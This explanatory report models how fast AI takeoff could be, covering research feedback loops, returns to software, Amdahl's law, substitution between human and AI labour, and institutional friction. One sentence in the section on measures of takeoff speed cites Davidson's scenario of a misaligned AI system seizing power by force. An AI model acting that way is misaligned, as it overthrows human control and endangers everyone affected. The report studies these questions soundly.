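# Modelling AI takeoff speed: AI-driven research acceleration and institutional friction

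## What a takeoff forecast predicts, and where friction can enter

AI takeoff is the period when AI goes from matching human experts to far exceeding them, or when its effects on the world grow from noticeable to enormous. Takeoff speed is how fast that happens. People who forecast a fast takeoff mostly rely on a feedback loop in which AI systems do part of AI research, the research yields better AI systems, and those systems do more of the research and do it better. Years of progress might then happen in months. People who doubt this forecast point to friction, meaning the ways that slow organisations, cautious customers, regulators and builders hold back a new technology. Interconnects' *Lossy self-improvement* predicts that friction will keep the trend closer to linear than exponential.

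In 1965, according to History of Information's *Irving John Good Originates the Concept of the Technological Singularity*, the British mathematician Irving John Good argued that a machine that far surpassed people at all intellectual work could design better machines, since designing machines is itself intellectual work, and that an "intelligence explosion" would "unquestionably" follow. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) point out in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* that an explosion need not follow, because each improvement may be harder to find than the one before, or the process may run short of something it needs. Many writers call this feedback loop recursive self-improvement. Researchers at METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, stopped using the phrase as a technical term after noticing that some people apply it to any feedback at all and others only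 to fully autonomous growth.

A weak version of the loop is already running. According to figures from the AI developer Anthropic, cited by Chan, Winter and colleagues in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026), AI wrote over 80% of the company's approved code by May 2026, up from low single digits in January 2025. But code is only part of research. In August 2026, AI completed 26% of research and development work with only high-level human supervision. Chan and colleagues concentrate on better software because a company can use an improved system for research almost at once, whereas better hardware usually takes years of manufacturing and construction.

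### Competing measures of takeoff speed

The classic measure of takeoff speed, from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*, is the time from human-level AI to AI far beyond human level. Bostrom's categories, as AI Impacts lists them, are slow (decades or centuries), moderate (months or years) and fast (minutes to days). Both "human-level" and "far beyond human level" are vague. Cotra (2026), in *Takeoff speeds rule everything around me*, observes that the people who expect artificial general intelligence (AGI) soonest often use a fairly undemanding definition of it, which makes the time from AGI to superintelligence look longer.

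The predicted speed of a takeoff depends on where the measurement starts. In *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff speeds*, the researcher Tom Davidson measures from when AI could readily do 20% of the cognitive tasks in the world economy to when it could do 100%, and gives roughly even odds that this takes less than three years. If takeoff is instead measured from 20% to 100% of AI research tasks, the odds drop to about 30%. Both figures describe the same predicted course of events. Davidson expects AI to take over AI research before it takes over the rest of the economy, so the economy-wide measurement starts later, when progress is already fast.

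Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, proposed in 2018 to define takeoff speed by economic output. He would call a takeoff slow if world output doubles over a complete four-year interval before it first doubles within a single year. Even a slow takeoff would be fast by ordinary standards, because doubling in four years takes growth of about 19% a year, against a recent rate of around 3%. AI Impacts found only two periods, both before 3000 BC, in which world output seems to have doubled without first doubling over an interval four times as long.

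*A “slow takeoff” might still look fast* describes a flaw in Christiano's test. Steady AI progress can still count as a fast takeoff because AI starts as a tiny part of the economy. Suppose everything else produces a constant 100 units a year while AI's contribution grows tenfold annually, from 0.3 to 3, 30 and 300. Total output is then 100.3, 103, 130 and 400. The first one-year doubling comes without a four-year doubling before it, so the takeoff counts as fast even though AI's growth rate never changed.

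Cotra measures takeoff speed in years of progress in physical technology per calendar year. A year of progress is the average annual advance in fields such as batteries, materials, robotics and spacecraft over the last 20 years or so. The forecast is how many of these years of progress would happen in each calendar year after AI automates all the intellectual work in those fields in, say, 2028. On the fast view Cotra describes, software feedback produces vastly superhuman AI within months while physical technology barely moves, and then centuries of invention happen in months or even days. On the slow view, the feedback also needs automated factories and chip production, so it builds up over years. Cotra suspects that most people who are unworried about AI risk expect no takeoff, and think automated science would only make research modestly faster or keep it from stagnating.

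Bostrom times takeoff by what AI systems can do, while Christiano and Cotra time it by what changes around them. Davidson (2023), in *Takeoff speeds report*, calls the first kind capabilities takeoff and the second impact takeoff. A forecaster has to choose between them before considering friction, because an obstacle that is trivial for one can be decisive for the other. In medicine, for example, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) puts the gap between human-level diagnostic accuracy in research settings and widespread use at three to five years, taken up by regulatory approval, clinical integration and training physicians. If the gap is four years and capabilities takeoff lasts six months, the effect on hospitals comes after four and a half years. Doubling the speed of AI research would bring that effect forward by three months, while halving the gap would bring it forward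 by two years without changing capabilities takeoff.

Those waiting times are for AI that still needs people to install it. According to the same report, coding assistants spread among software developers within one to four years of release. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) presents the argument that much more capable systems could solve their own deployment problems. Impact takeoff can therefore be slower or faster than capability takeoff. In Davidson's extreme example, capability climbs gradually while regulation keeps AI almost entirely out of the economy, and the impact comes suddenly when a misaligned system seizes power by force. Davidson also warns that the report's own impact figures leave out various possible delays, so they don't fully account for friction.

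Some public disagreement about AI arises because people are forecasting different things, such as when AI will reach a given capability and when it will affect the economy. Sarma and colleagues note that a computer scientist who predicts AGI by 2030 and an economist who predicts no major effect on jobs until 2045 may both be right. In an October 2026 interview reported in a revised version of *The Tragedy of Productivity* (2025), the economist Daron Acemoglu conceded that AI agents had arrived sooner than expected but still held that firms were slow to use them in production.

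### Bottlenecks and frictions

A bottleneck is a scarce input or undone task that limits output for technical reasons, however abundant the other inputs are. In Davidson's growth model, physical capital is a clear bottleneck. If the stock of machines and buildings and the level of technology are fixed, an infinite supply of thinking raises GDP only about fourfold, because thinking can't replace the materials in a house. A friction is a delay, cost, limit or veto that comes from how people, firms, markets and governments act, such as a hospital's wait for a regulator's approval.

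A rough test for institutional friction is whether the obstacle would disappear if everyone involved agreed tomorrow to remove it. Agreement could end a delay in approving a house, but the builders would still need bricks. Some obstacles are only partly institutional. A data centre that takes three years might need two for construction and one for permits. A model should represent these separately, because a government's change of mind could shorten only the time spent on permits.

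Researchers use "friction" to mean different things, so a parameter borrowed from one paper may not fit another's definition. Chan and colleagues use "frictions" for diminishing returns, limits on compute and data, hard-to-automate tasks and long training runs, nearly all of which are technical. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish technical limits from institutional ones. They write that "automatability does not imply automation", because regulation or slow diffusion might lead companies to keep employing human researchers after AI could replace them.

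### Four forms of friction in a model

The simplest form of friction is a delay. If firms always take two years to adopt a new system, the adoption curve has the same shape as the capability curve but runs two years later. If the delay shrinks over time, the adoption curve is steeper than the capability curve. Suppose one capability appears in January 2028 and takes five years to spread, while a stronger one appears in January 2030 and takes three and a half. Their effects arrive only six months apart. A delay inside the research loop slows capability growth itself, because it recurs with every generation of AI. If each generation doubles some measure of capability and takes six months to build, capability grows fourfold in a year. A three-month review before each new generation cuts that to about two and a half times.

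A limit on speed caps how much can pass through a step in a given period. An agency that can assess 100 AI products a year needs one year for 100 products and five years for 500, so the wait lengthens as AI development accelerates. *Too fast to adjust* (2026) applies the same reasoning to workers displaced by AI. Retraining and rehiring have limited capacity, so faster adoption lengthens the queue, and more of the people in it leave the labour force long-term. The paper is about harm to workers and doesn't claim that the queue slows AI down, though the queue could do so if the harm provoked a political response.

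Added cost affects whether firms adopt AI. Small and medium-sized firms employ 60% of the world's workers, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, and integration costs can be prohibitive for them. This friction tends to shrink as AI improves and saves firms more money, whereas a legal waiting period does not. A $50,000 integration project pays for itself in 20 months if it saves $30,000 a year, and in five months if it saves $120,000 a year. Adding the full adoption cost to Davidson's forecast could count part of it twice, because Davidson's starting point already treats a task as one that AI can "readily" perform only if changing the workflow would be profitable and would take less than a year.

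The last form of friction is the chance that a court, a government or a company's own board halts the work. Chan and colleagues, for instance, want policymakers to develop options for pausing particular AI research workloads. With a 10% chance of a halt each year, the chance of at least one halt is 27% over three years and 5% over six months, so a short takeoff is less exposed than a long one (unless the speed itself alarms people into acting). A forecast should model this risk as two branches, one where progress continues and one where it halts, rather than as a slightly lower growth rate, because the average matches neither outcome.

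### From an idea to a data centre

Suppose an AI agent at a large developer proposes a change to the training method that would cut the computing needed to reach a given level of capability by a fifth. This would raise algorithmic efficiency, the inverse of that computing requirement, by 25%. The proposal still has to go through several people before the developer adopts it.

| Step | What happens | Where friction can act |
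|---|---|---|
| Idea | The agent proposes the change, along with hundreds of others | Senior staff can read only so many proposals (limit on speed) |
| Experiment | The company tries it on small models | Teams wait for their turn on shared chips (delay) |
| Training run | The change goes into a large model | Company rules or government conditions block the run (chance of being stopped) |
| Release | Customers get access | Safety tests and legal review take time (delay); a regulator refuses (chance of being stopped) |
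| Adoption by firms | Customers rebuild their work around the model | Integration and retraining are expensive (added cost); some sectors need approval (delay) |
| Revenue | Customers pay | Contracts and budgets come up for renewal once a year (delay) |
| New data centres | The developer buys more computing | Permits take time (delay); local opponents defeat a project (chance of being stopped) |

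Technical limits can also slow a takeoff. Chan and colleagues report that large training runs can take three months or more, although developers can also improve an existing model without training a new one from scratch.

The path feeds back into research at two points. After the training run, the developer can put the new model to work on the next idea before releasing it to customers. This short loop drives a software intelligence explosion, in which AI progress keeps accelerating through better software on a fixed stock of chips. In the long loop, the developer earns revenue from customers and spends it on chips to build more capable models, which bring in more revenue. Cunningham and colleagues consider it self-evident that the long loop already operates within a single firm, even without much effect on the wider economy.

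Friction after release affects capability takeoff only through the long loop. If the short loop can complete a takeoff in six months, slow customers and slow permits hardly matter, because data centres funded by the new revenue would not open in time. But if takeoff needs ten years and many times more chips, customers and permits help determine its speed. Success with customers can also hinder research. Leicht argues in *homeostatic ai progress* that a sudden hit product forces a developer to divert substantial resources to serving users, and pulls the company towards a form of organisation better suited to products than research.

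### Elasticities and growth rates

Models represent the links along this path with growth rates and elasticities. A growth rate is the percentage by which something rises in a year. An elasticity is the percentage change in an output that results from a one per cent change in one input when the other inputs stay the same.

If a laboratory's rate of progress has an elasticity of 0.5 with respect to research labour, one per cent more labour raises that rate by about half a per cent. If the elasticity stays constant, the rate varies with labour raised to the power 0.5, so twice the labour gives 1.41 times the rate and four times the labour gives twice the rate. When a company announces that AI has made its researchers four times as productive, that figure is the labour uplift. With an elasticity of 0.5, the pace of progress, meaning AI progress per calendar year relative to an earlier rate,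 has only doubled. This is a single increase in the pace, which is different from a pace that keeps rising.

Elasticities multiply along a chain. If one per cent more algorithmic efficiency raises capability by 0.6%, and one per cent more capability raises the rate of progress by 0.5%, the elasticity from efficiency to progress is 0.3, and the agent's 25% gain speeds up later research by about 7%. Friction can lower an elasticity. When senior staff already have more proposals than they can read, extra AI researchers add nothing, and the elasticity at that step falls towards zero. An added cost does not change the elasticity, but it slows the growth of the input because the same budget buys less of it. Whether the loop can keep accelerating without growth in outside inputs depends on the size of the elasticities around it.

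## Writing the research feedback loop as an equation

Most models of AI speeding up AI research start from an equation that the economist Charles Jones published in 1995 to explain technological progress in general. It relates the speed of progress to the amount of research and to how much researchers have already discovered. When AI replaces the researchers, the equation gives a condition for progress to keep accelerating on its own.

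### The Jones equation

Let A stand for the level of technology, in this case algorithmic efficiency, and L for research effort, such as the number of researchers. The equation is:

rate of improvement in A = δ × L^λ × A^(1−β)

The constant δ (delta) is the productivity of each researcher. The exponent λ (lambda) is the elasticity of the rate of improvement with respect to research effort. Modellers set λ at 1 or lower because researchers working in parallel duplicate some of each other's work and have to coordinate. If λ is 0.6, doubling the number of researchers raises the rate of improvement by about 50%.

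The exponent β (beta) measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. Its effect is easier to see if we divide both sides by A, which turns the rate of improvement into a percentage growth rate:

growth rate of A = δ × L^λ × A^(−β)

If β were zero, a research team of constant size would improve A by the same percentage every year. If β is 0.25, A's growth rate under a constant team falls by 16% each time A doubles, so the team has to keep expanding to maintain it.

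Industries outside AI have had to keep increasing their research effort for decades to sustain progress. *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2020) found that doubling the density of computer chips takes more than 18 times as many researchers as it did in the early 1970s. Conversable Economist (2020) quotes the paper's estimate that research productivity in semiconductors falls by 7% a year. At that rate, the industry must double its research effort about every ten years to keep chip density growing at the same pace. Density kept growing exponentially because companies kept hiring researchers. The question for AI is whether better AI can supply the extra research effort.

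### When AI does the research

Suppose AI takes over all of the research. If efficiency doubles, the same chips can run twice as many AI researchers, so research effort becomes L = K × A, where K is the stock of computing power. (This assumes that models get cheaper to run as fast as they get cheaper to train.) Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, substitutes this into the Jones equation. The growth rate becomes:

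growth rate of A = δ × K^λ × A^(λ−β)

Better software now adds AI researchers, which raises the growth rate through λ, but it also uses up the easier ideas, which lowers the growth rate through β. With a fixed stock of chips, progress accelerates only if λ is larger than β. Ord describes this model as something of a lower bound, because it assumes that better software only makes AI researchers cheaper, while a company could also make them more intelligent.

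Cunningham and colleagues derive a more general condition that doesn't depend on counting AI researchers. They add up the ways in which a one per cent rise in algorithmic efficiency affects later improvements. Progress accelerates if:

direct effect of past progress + (effect of efficiency on capability × effect of capability on research) > 1

Each effect is an elasticity. The direct effect is 1−β in the Jones equation, and the product in brackets measures the strength of the loop through capability. The threshold is 1 because the growth rate is the yearly improvement in efficiency divided by its level. If efficiency rises by 1% and the yearly improvement rises by more than 1%, the growth rate goes up.

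In Ord's version, the loop through capability has strength λ, so the condition is 1 − β + λ > 1, which again means λ must exceed β. With the elasticities of 0.6 and 0.5 from the earlier example, the loop adds 0.3, and progress accelerates only if the direct effect is above 0.7. According to Cunningham and colleagues, the direct effect is well below 1 in industries from agriculture to semiconductors, and studies of AI algorithms also put it below 1. Any acceleration therefore has to come from the loop through capability, which is weaker if research still needs people or additional chips. Their rough calibration puts the sum of the two effects below 1 for now.

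### Fizzling out, steady growth and acceleration

The sum on the left of the condition, the total elasticity, determines which of three regimes AI progress follows. Below 1, progress "fizzles out", meaning that technology keeps improving without limit but its growth rate falls. At exactly 1, growth is exponential. Above 1, growth accelerates.

Suppose the total elasticity is 1.2, so that the growth rate rises with A to the power 0.2. Each doubling of A then multiplies the growth rate by 2^0.2, or about 1.15, so the next doubling takes 0.87 times as long. If the first doubling takes six months, the next three take 5.2, 4.5 and 4.0 months. The infinite series sums to 6 ÷ (1 − 0.87), or about 46 months, so under this equation A becomes infinite before the end of the fourth year. If the total elasticity is 0.8 instead, each doubling takes 1.15 times as long as the last, so the first four take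 6, 6.9, 7.9 and 9.1 months.

| Total elasticity | Time for each doubling | Gain after 12 months | After 24 months | After 36 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 1.15 times the last | 3.7-fold | 10-fold | 24-fold |
| 1.0 | Same as the last | 4-fold | 16-fold | 64-fold |
| 1.2 | 0.87 times the last | 4.5-fold | 38-fold | about 1,800-fold |

The regimes differ widely after three years but are hard to distinguish after one, when the gain in the accelerating case is only about a fifth larger than in the fizzling case. Cunningham and colleagues list estimates of the actual yearly gain in overall algorithmic efficiency ranging from 3.5-fold to tenfold, so a forecaster with only a year of such data could not tell which row of the table the world was in.

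### Returns to software

It is difficult to measure λ and β separately. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), by Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson, combines them in a single number, r, the returns to software research. It is the number of times software doubles when the total research ever done on it doubles. In the Jones equation, r equals λ divided by β, so progress accelerates if r is above 1. This helps because researchers can estimate r from the period when people did the research, by dividing the growth rate of software by the growth rate of research effort.

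Eth and Davidson illustrate r with AI researchers that each write one paper a month. The first doubling of efficiency takes two papers, so one researcher needs two months, after which the same chips can run two researchers. If the next doubling takes six papers, the two researchers need three months. If the one after that takes 18 papers, four researchers need four and a half months. The workforce doubles each time but the work triples, so progress slows. If the work grew by only half each time, the second doubling would take a month and a half, and efficiency in the model would become infinite after eight months. If the work exactly doubled each time, every doubling of efficiency would take the same time, which corresponds to an r of 1.

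The best data come from computer vision, where Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI trends, estimated an r of 1.4, with a range from 0.8 to 2.4. Its central estimates for other kinds of software include 0.8 for computer chess and 3.5 for programs that solve logic problems. These figures measure efficiency and leave out most gains in capability and the improvements developers make to a model after its main training. Forethought therefore raises the estimate for AI software to between 1 and 4. It then lowers the estimate to between 0.5 and 2 for a world with a fixed stock of chips, since past researchers had more computing power for experiments each year. Within that range, progress could either accelerate or fizzle out.

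Full automation of research therefore does not by itself imply an explosion. It suddenly increases research effort and, with it, the growth rate, but progress then slows down if r is below 1. Progress could still be very fast for a while. In one of Forethought's examples, r is 0.7 and software takes a month to double just after full automation. The next four doublings take 41, 55, 74 and 100 days. Software still improves about thirtyfold in under a year, perhaps similar to the current yearly improvement from better software and more computing combined.

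### How big and how fast an explosion might be

The value of r determines whether progress accelerates, but a forecast also requires estimates of how fast progress is at the start and how far it can go. Davidson and Houlden (2025), in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, simulate what happens after AI can replace every researcher at a company with 30 equally capable copies, each thinking 30 times as fast. They hold the company's computing power constant, choose a range for each uncertain quantity, and run the simulation many times, drawing new random values from those ranges each time.

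| Quantity | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Initial speed-up of software progress | 2 times | 8 times | 32 times |
| Returns to software, r | 0.4 | 1.2 | 3.6 |
| Room for improvement before software reaches its limits, in years of progress at the recent rate | 6 | 11 | 16 |
| Elasticity of software progress with respect to parallel AI labour | 0.15 | 0.3 | 0.6 |

The last quantity determines how quickly progress speeds up or slows down. In Forethought's simpler calculation, which ignores duplicated effort and the need for experiments, each doubling takes 63% as long as the one before if r is 3. With the same r and Davidson and Houlden's middle value of 0.3, each doubling takes 87% as long, as in the accelerating row of the table above. If r is 1.2 instead, still with the value of 0.3, each doubling takes 97% as long, so progress barely accelerates.

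Davidson and Houlden also let r fall steadily as software improves, until it reaches zero at the limit. If r starts at 1.2, it drops below 1 a sixth of the way to the limit, and acceleration ends. On the middle estimate of the distance to the limit, this happens after a little under two years' worth of progress.

Davidson and Houlden's main estimate is a probability of about 60% that more than three years of overall AI progress, measured at the recent rate, would happen within one year, and about 20% that more than ten years would. Since they attribute half of recent progress to software and half to computing power, software alone has to advance by six years to deliver three years of overall progress. They also assume that nobody pauses to understand the new systems, check that they are safe or assess legal risks. The 60% therefore excludes friction inside the company, which can only lower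 it.

The initial speed-up accounts for most of the one-year result. If software progress jumped to a new speed and stayed there, it would have to be six times as fast as before to fit three years of overall progress into one, and twenty times as fast to fit in ten years. Davidson and Houlden's range for the initial speed-up implies a 60% chance of the first and a 17% chance of the second, while their full simulation gives 57% and 18%. Over a whole year, the runs in which progress later accelerates seem to be roughly offset by those in which it slows. Feedback matters more over four months, where the simulation gives a 41% chance of three years of progress, compared with 21% if the speed stayed constant after the jump.

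The evidence for the forecast's initial speed-up therefore deserves close attention. Davidson and Houlden base their estimate on interviews, surveys, earlier forecasts and a simple economic model, which mostly suggest a speed-up of five to 28 times. One survey had five respondents, whose estimates for overall AI progress ranged from twofold to twentyfold. Davidson and Houlden chose a lower middle value of eight, partly because weaker AI systems may already have made the easiest improvements by then.

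Another objection is that percentages from a simulation look more precise than the guesses that went into them. The middle value of r, for example, depends heavily on judgement. Davidson and Houlden start with 1.4 from computer vision and double it to 2.8, because more efficient training also allows more capable models. They raise it to 4 to account for improvements after the main training. Then they lower it to 3 and then 1.7 because the stock of chips no longer grows, and to 1.2 because returns will probably worsen by the time AI takes over. Without the increase for improvements after training, the same steps end at about 0.8, and progress slows from the start.

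The limit on software is even less certain. Davidson and Houlden assume that training could become between a million and ten thousand trillion times as efficient. They compare AI training with human learning and then guess how far AI could surpass it, through better data or learning algorithms, for instance. The largest historical gain they cite is a hundredfold over three years. They acknowledge this uncertainty and write that readers should take at most one significant figure seriously. The model is still useful because anyone can change an assumption and recalculate the result, which is harder with a verbal argument. In a variant where AI gradually speeds up research before full automation, the chance of ten years of progress in one year rises to about a third, mainly because Davidson and Houlden also chose higher values for r and for the room for improvement.

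### Why acceleration may not last

Even if the total elasticity is above 1 today, it may later fall. Cunningham and colleagues expect "growth spurts", because AI will probably be better at improving some parts of AI development than others. Suppose training a model has two stages that each use 50 units of computing, and AI can improve only one of them. Making that stage ten times as efficient reduces the total from 100 units to 55, which makes training 1.8 times as efficient overall. Another tenfold improvement reduces the total to 50.5, a gain of only 9%, and progress stalls until AI can improve the other stage.

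Some parts of the process also have little room left to improve. If a program uses half of a chip's capacity, programmers can at most double its efficiency. Cunningham and colleagues expect AI to help most where results are easy to check, such as in making models less expensive to run, and less in designing new model architectures. Early measurements from the easily checked areas could therefore make the whole feedback loop look stronger than it is.

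Ord adds a limit that the Jones equation leaves out. In the equation, every improvement helps with the next one immediately. But a company has to find an improvement, build it into a system and put that system to work, and Ord calls the time this takes the generation time. If the generation time has a minimum, AI can complete only a finite number of rounds before any given date, so growth can't become infinite by that date, however large the gain from each round. Infinite growth would require the generation time to shrink towards zero fast enough to fit infinitely many rounds into a finite time, which Ord thinks is very unlikely. Some loops, such as rewriting the software tools around a model, take seconds, but on their own they would soon run out of improvements. Others take months or, for new chip-making machines, decades.

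Suppose the worked example has a minimum generation time, so that each round takes at least a month, and each round at most doubles efficiency. Progress follows the accelerating path until about month 39, when efficiency is roughly 8,000 times its starting level and doublings take a month. After that, efficiency doubles once a month. By month 46, when efficiency became infinite under the original equation, it has risen more than a millionfold. From month 39 onwards, the speed of progress depends on the generation time and hardly at all on r.

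If an explosion happens, Ord expects growth to accelerate while AI shortens the generation time, continue as a faster exponential once the time can't shrink further, and then level off as AI approaches some limit. Growth can also accelerate forever without reaching infinity on any date. For example, if capability grew by 10% in one month, 20% in the next, 30% in the one after, and so on, growth would be faster than any exponential. Even a constant tenfold speed-up would fit a decade of progress into each year.

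These results limit what a forecaster can learn from measurements. An elasticity above 1 is evidence that progress is accelerating now, but whether growth would become infinite depends on how the elasticity and the generation time behave at levels that nobody has reached. Ord suggests that AI developers should have to report their generation times. The choice of measure also matters. METR's time horizon, the length of the tasks (in human working time) that an AI system can complete with a given reliability, could go to infinity just because a system stopped making mistakes on one kind of computer task, even if it still lacked creativity or the ability to learn from few examples.

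## Allowing for research work that AI cannot do

Until AI can take over all of AI research, people will do part of the work, and that part can delay the rest. The Jones equation leaves this out because it treats researchers as interchangeable. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, gives the example of Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models. If researchers were interchangeable, enough first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Radford.

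### Amdahl's law

In computing, Amdahl's law gives the most that a process can gain when only part of it gets faster:

overall speed-up = 1 ÷ ((1 − p) + p ÷ s)

Here p is the share of the original time spent on the part that gets faster, and s is how many times faster that part becomes. Suppose a research project takes 100 days, with 90 days of coding and analysis and 10 days of deciding what to try next. If AI makes the coding and analysis ten times as fast, the project takes 19 days, a speed-up of 5.3 times. Another tenfold improvement saves only about eight more days. Even if the coding and analysis took no time, the project would take 10 days, so the speed-up cannot exceed ten times.

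Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that human code review became a bottleneck at the company once AI was writing most of the code.

The law is a useful check on forecasts of very large speed-ups. *AI 2027* is a fast-takeoff scenario published in 2025 by the forecasting group AI Futures Project. According to *AI 2027 is a Bet Against Amdahl's Law*, the group forecasts that AI research will go 25 times as fast with superhuman AI researchers and 250 times as fast with superintelligent ones. For a 25-fold speed-up, the work that stays slow can take at most 4% of the original time, or four days of the 100-day project. For a 250-fold speed-up, it must take less than ten hours. Someone who accepts these figures must think either that AI will speed up almost everything or that researchers will find ways to do less of the work that stays slow. Amdahl's law by itself doesn't allow for the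 second possibility, because in it the project always needs the same ten days of decisions.

### How far AI labour can replace human work

Researchers can often make up for a shortage of one kind of work with more of another. For example, a team with little time to choose its experiments carefully could run more of them. Economists measure this flexibility with the elasticity of substitution, σ (sigma). If one input becomes 1% more expensive relative to another, users shift the ratio of the two by σ% towards the cheaper one. When σ is zero, the inputs only work in fixed proportions, as in Amdahl's law. When σ is below 1, an abundant input helps but can't fully make up for a scarce one.

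A production function with constant elasticity of substitution (CES) assumes that σ stays the same however much of each input there is. Tadepalli's version for AI research is:

R = [α^(1/σ) × X^((σ−1)/σ) + (1−α)^(1/σ) × L^((σ−1)/σ)]^(σ/(σ−1))

R is research output, which replaces research effort in the Jones equation. α (alpha) is the share of research tasks that AI can do. L is the number of human researchers, and X is the amount of AI labour, measured as the equivalent number of human researchers. The formula applies when AI labour is plentiful enough that people work only on the tasks AI can't do.

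If AI labour becomes unlimited, the term with X in it shrinks to zero, because σ is below 1 and the exponent on X is therefore negative. What remains is a ceiling on research output:

maximum R = L × (1−α)^(−1/(1−σ))

With 90% of tasks automated and σ at zero, the ceiling is ten times what the human researchers could produce alone, just as in Amdahl's law. The researchers now concentrate on a tenth of the tasks, so each of those tasks gets ten times as much labour. At a σ of 0.61, the value Tadepalli uses, the ceiling is about 366 times what they could produce alone.

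| Elasticity of substitution, σ | Ceiling with 50% of tasks automated | Ceiling with 90% automated |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 times | 10 times |
| 0.5 | 4 times | 100 times |
| 0.61 | 5.9 times | 366 times |
| 0.67 | 8.2 times | about 1,070 times |
| 0.83 | 59 times | about 760,000 times |

The ceiling depends heavily on σ, and nobody has measured σ for AI and human labour in AI research. Tadepalli takes 0.61 from GATE, Epoch AI's model of how automation affects the economy, which gives a range of 0.17 to 0.83. Other models of AI-driven growth use 0.5 or 0.67. All these values draw on estimates of how easily machines replace workers across the whole economy, and research at an AI company may be quite different.

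These are ceilings on research output, and the pace of progress rises by less than output does. If λ, the elasticity of progress with respect to research effort, is 0.6, then multiplying research output by 366 makes progress about 35 times as fast at first, and multiplying output by ten makes progress about four times as fast.

The formula also gives a rough estimate for the present. *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work* (Campbell, 2026) reports the company's August 2026 figure, and Chan and colleagues say the share was 1% in March. If AI could do exactly that 26% of tasks and no others, unlimited AI labour would raise research output by 35% if σ is zero and roughly double it if σ is 0.61. This probably understates the potential gain, because AI also helps people with work it doesn't lead.

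### Why an explosion needs both capability and efficiency

Tadepalli distinguishes two ways AI can get better at research. Capability, α in the formula, is the share of research tasks that AI can do at all. Efficiency is the research output per unit of computing power on those tasks. It determines how much AI labour, X, a fixed stock of chips can supply. Doing an automated task better also counts as efficiency, because Tadepalli treats high-quality work as equivalent to a larger quantity of adequate work.

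With half of the tasks automated and σ at 0.61, AI labour equal to ten times the human workforce raises research output to 4.3 times its original level. A hundred times the workforce raises it to 5.5 times, and a thousand times to 5.8. By then, making AI more efficient adds very little, because people can't keep up with the other half of the work.

If AI becomes more capable but not more efficient, the same chips have to cover more tasks. Research output cannot exceed L + X, the combined supply of human and AI labour. With AI labour equal to ten times the human workforce, output reaches about 11 times its original level when 90% of tasks are automated, and automating the rest adds almost nothing. With 90% of tasks still automated, increasing AI labour to a hundred times the human workforce raises output to 68 times its original level.

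An explosion therefore has two conditions, and Tadepalli expresses each as a rate of return like Forethought's r. Suppose that a 1% rise in the level of AI technology raises efficiency by η% (eta) and shrinks the share of tasks that only people can do by μ% (mu). Then:

efficiency returns = λη ÷ β

capability returns = λμ ÷ ((1−σ)β)

As before, β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. Efficiency returns are the number of times AI labour doubles when the total research ever done doubles, and capability returns are the number of times the ceiling doubles for the same doubling of research. Both must be above 1 for progress to keep accelerating, and in the long run the lower one determines how strongly it accelerates. In Tadepalli's model, people always keep some of the tasks, but progress can still accelerate without limit if the share they keep shrinks fast enough.

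#### Estimating the returns

Tadepalli estimates efficiency returns by dividing the growth rate of efficiency by that of research staff. Efficiency grows about 2.5-fold a year and staff about 2.4-fold, or 0.92 and 0.86 in natural logarithms, which gives a ratio of 1.07.

Capability is harder to measure because no public list of AI research tasks exists. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes tracking how much AI research is done by AI. Anthropic sorted its own work into 378 categories and rated how far AI had automated each, but according to Tadepalli, it published only the totals. Tadepalli instead uses METR's time horizon and assumes that AI can do every research task shorter than the horizon and none longer.

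The calculation also depends on how much research work consists of long tasks. Tadepalli estimates from the measured human completion times of 96 tasks in METR's tests that each doubling of the time horizon automates about 60% of the work people still do. The time horizon has doubled every 131 days since 2023, and Tadepalli attributes 46% of that growth to software and the rest to more computing power. Combining these figures with a σ of 0.61 and the growth in staff gives capability returns of 3.45. If people still did 10% of the tasks, doubling the total research ever done would cut their share to about 4% and raise the ceiling about 11-fold.

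To find out how much the uncertainty in these inputs matters, Tadepalli drew 200,000 random combinations of values from plausible ranges.

| | Main estimate | 95% interval | Share of draws above 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability returns | 3.45 | 0.60 to 8.22 | 85% |
| Efficiency returns | 1.07 | 0.45 to 2.52 | 56% |
| Both (an explosion) | | | 49% |

Capability returns are higher in the main estimate than in the simulation, where their median is only 2.01. For both σ and the task-length figure, nearly three-quarters of the simulation's draws fall below the main estimate's value. The task-length figure is also fragile. Tadepalli fits it to the 15 tasks that took people more than four hours, none of which took longer than 18.5 hours. Fitting it to every task over one hour would reduce capability returns to about 1.4. Setting σ to zero would have about the same effect, and making both changes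 would reduce them to about 0.5.

Efficiency is the lower of the two returns in 80% of draws, and the rate of efficiency progress alone accounts for 45% of the uncertainty about whether an explosion occurs. The other five inputs together account for 24%, and interactions among the inputs account for the rest. No explosion occurs in the fifth of draws with the slowest efficiency progress, while 85% of draws in the fastest fifth produce one.

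Published estimates of efficiency progress disagree by a factor of more than ten, and Tadepalli takes a weighted average of four of them. He gives half the weight to the estimate closest to the quantity used in the model, which is based on the falling price of running open models at a fixed score on a test of graduate-level science questions. Used alone, this estimate would raise efficiency returns to 1.36. Another estimate would put them at about 0.1, because it counts only improvements that work equally well at every scale of computing, which amount to a 2.6-fold gain over 11 years.

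Tadepalli warns against reading the 49% as the probability of an explosion. It is the share of draws from ranges chosen to span the published evidence, some of which covers mismatched periods. For example, staff growth is measured mostly since late 2022, while the price data run from April 2024 to November 2025. The finding that efficiency is the more likely obstacle is more robust, and it helps show where friction would matter. On the main estimates, anything that lowered efficiency returns by about 6% would prevent an explosion, while capability returns could fall by more than two-thirds before making a difference.

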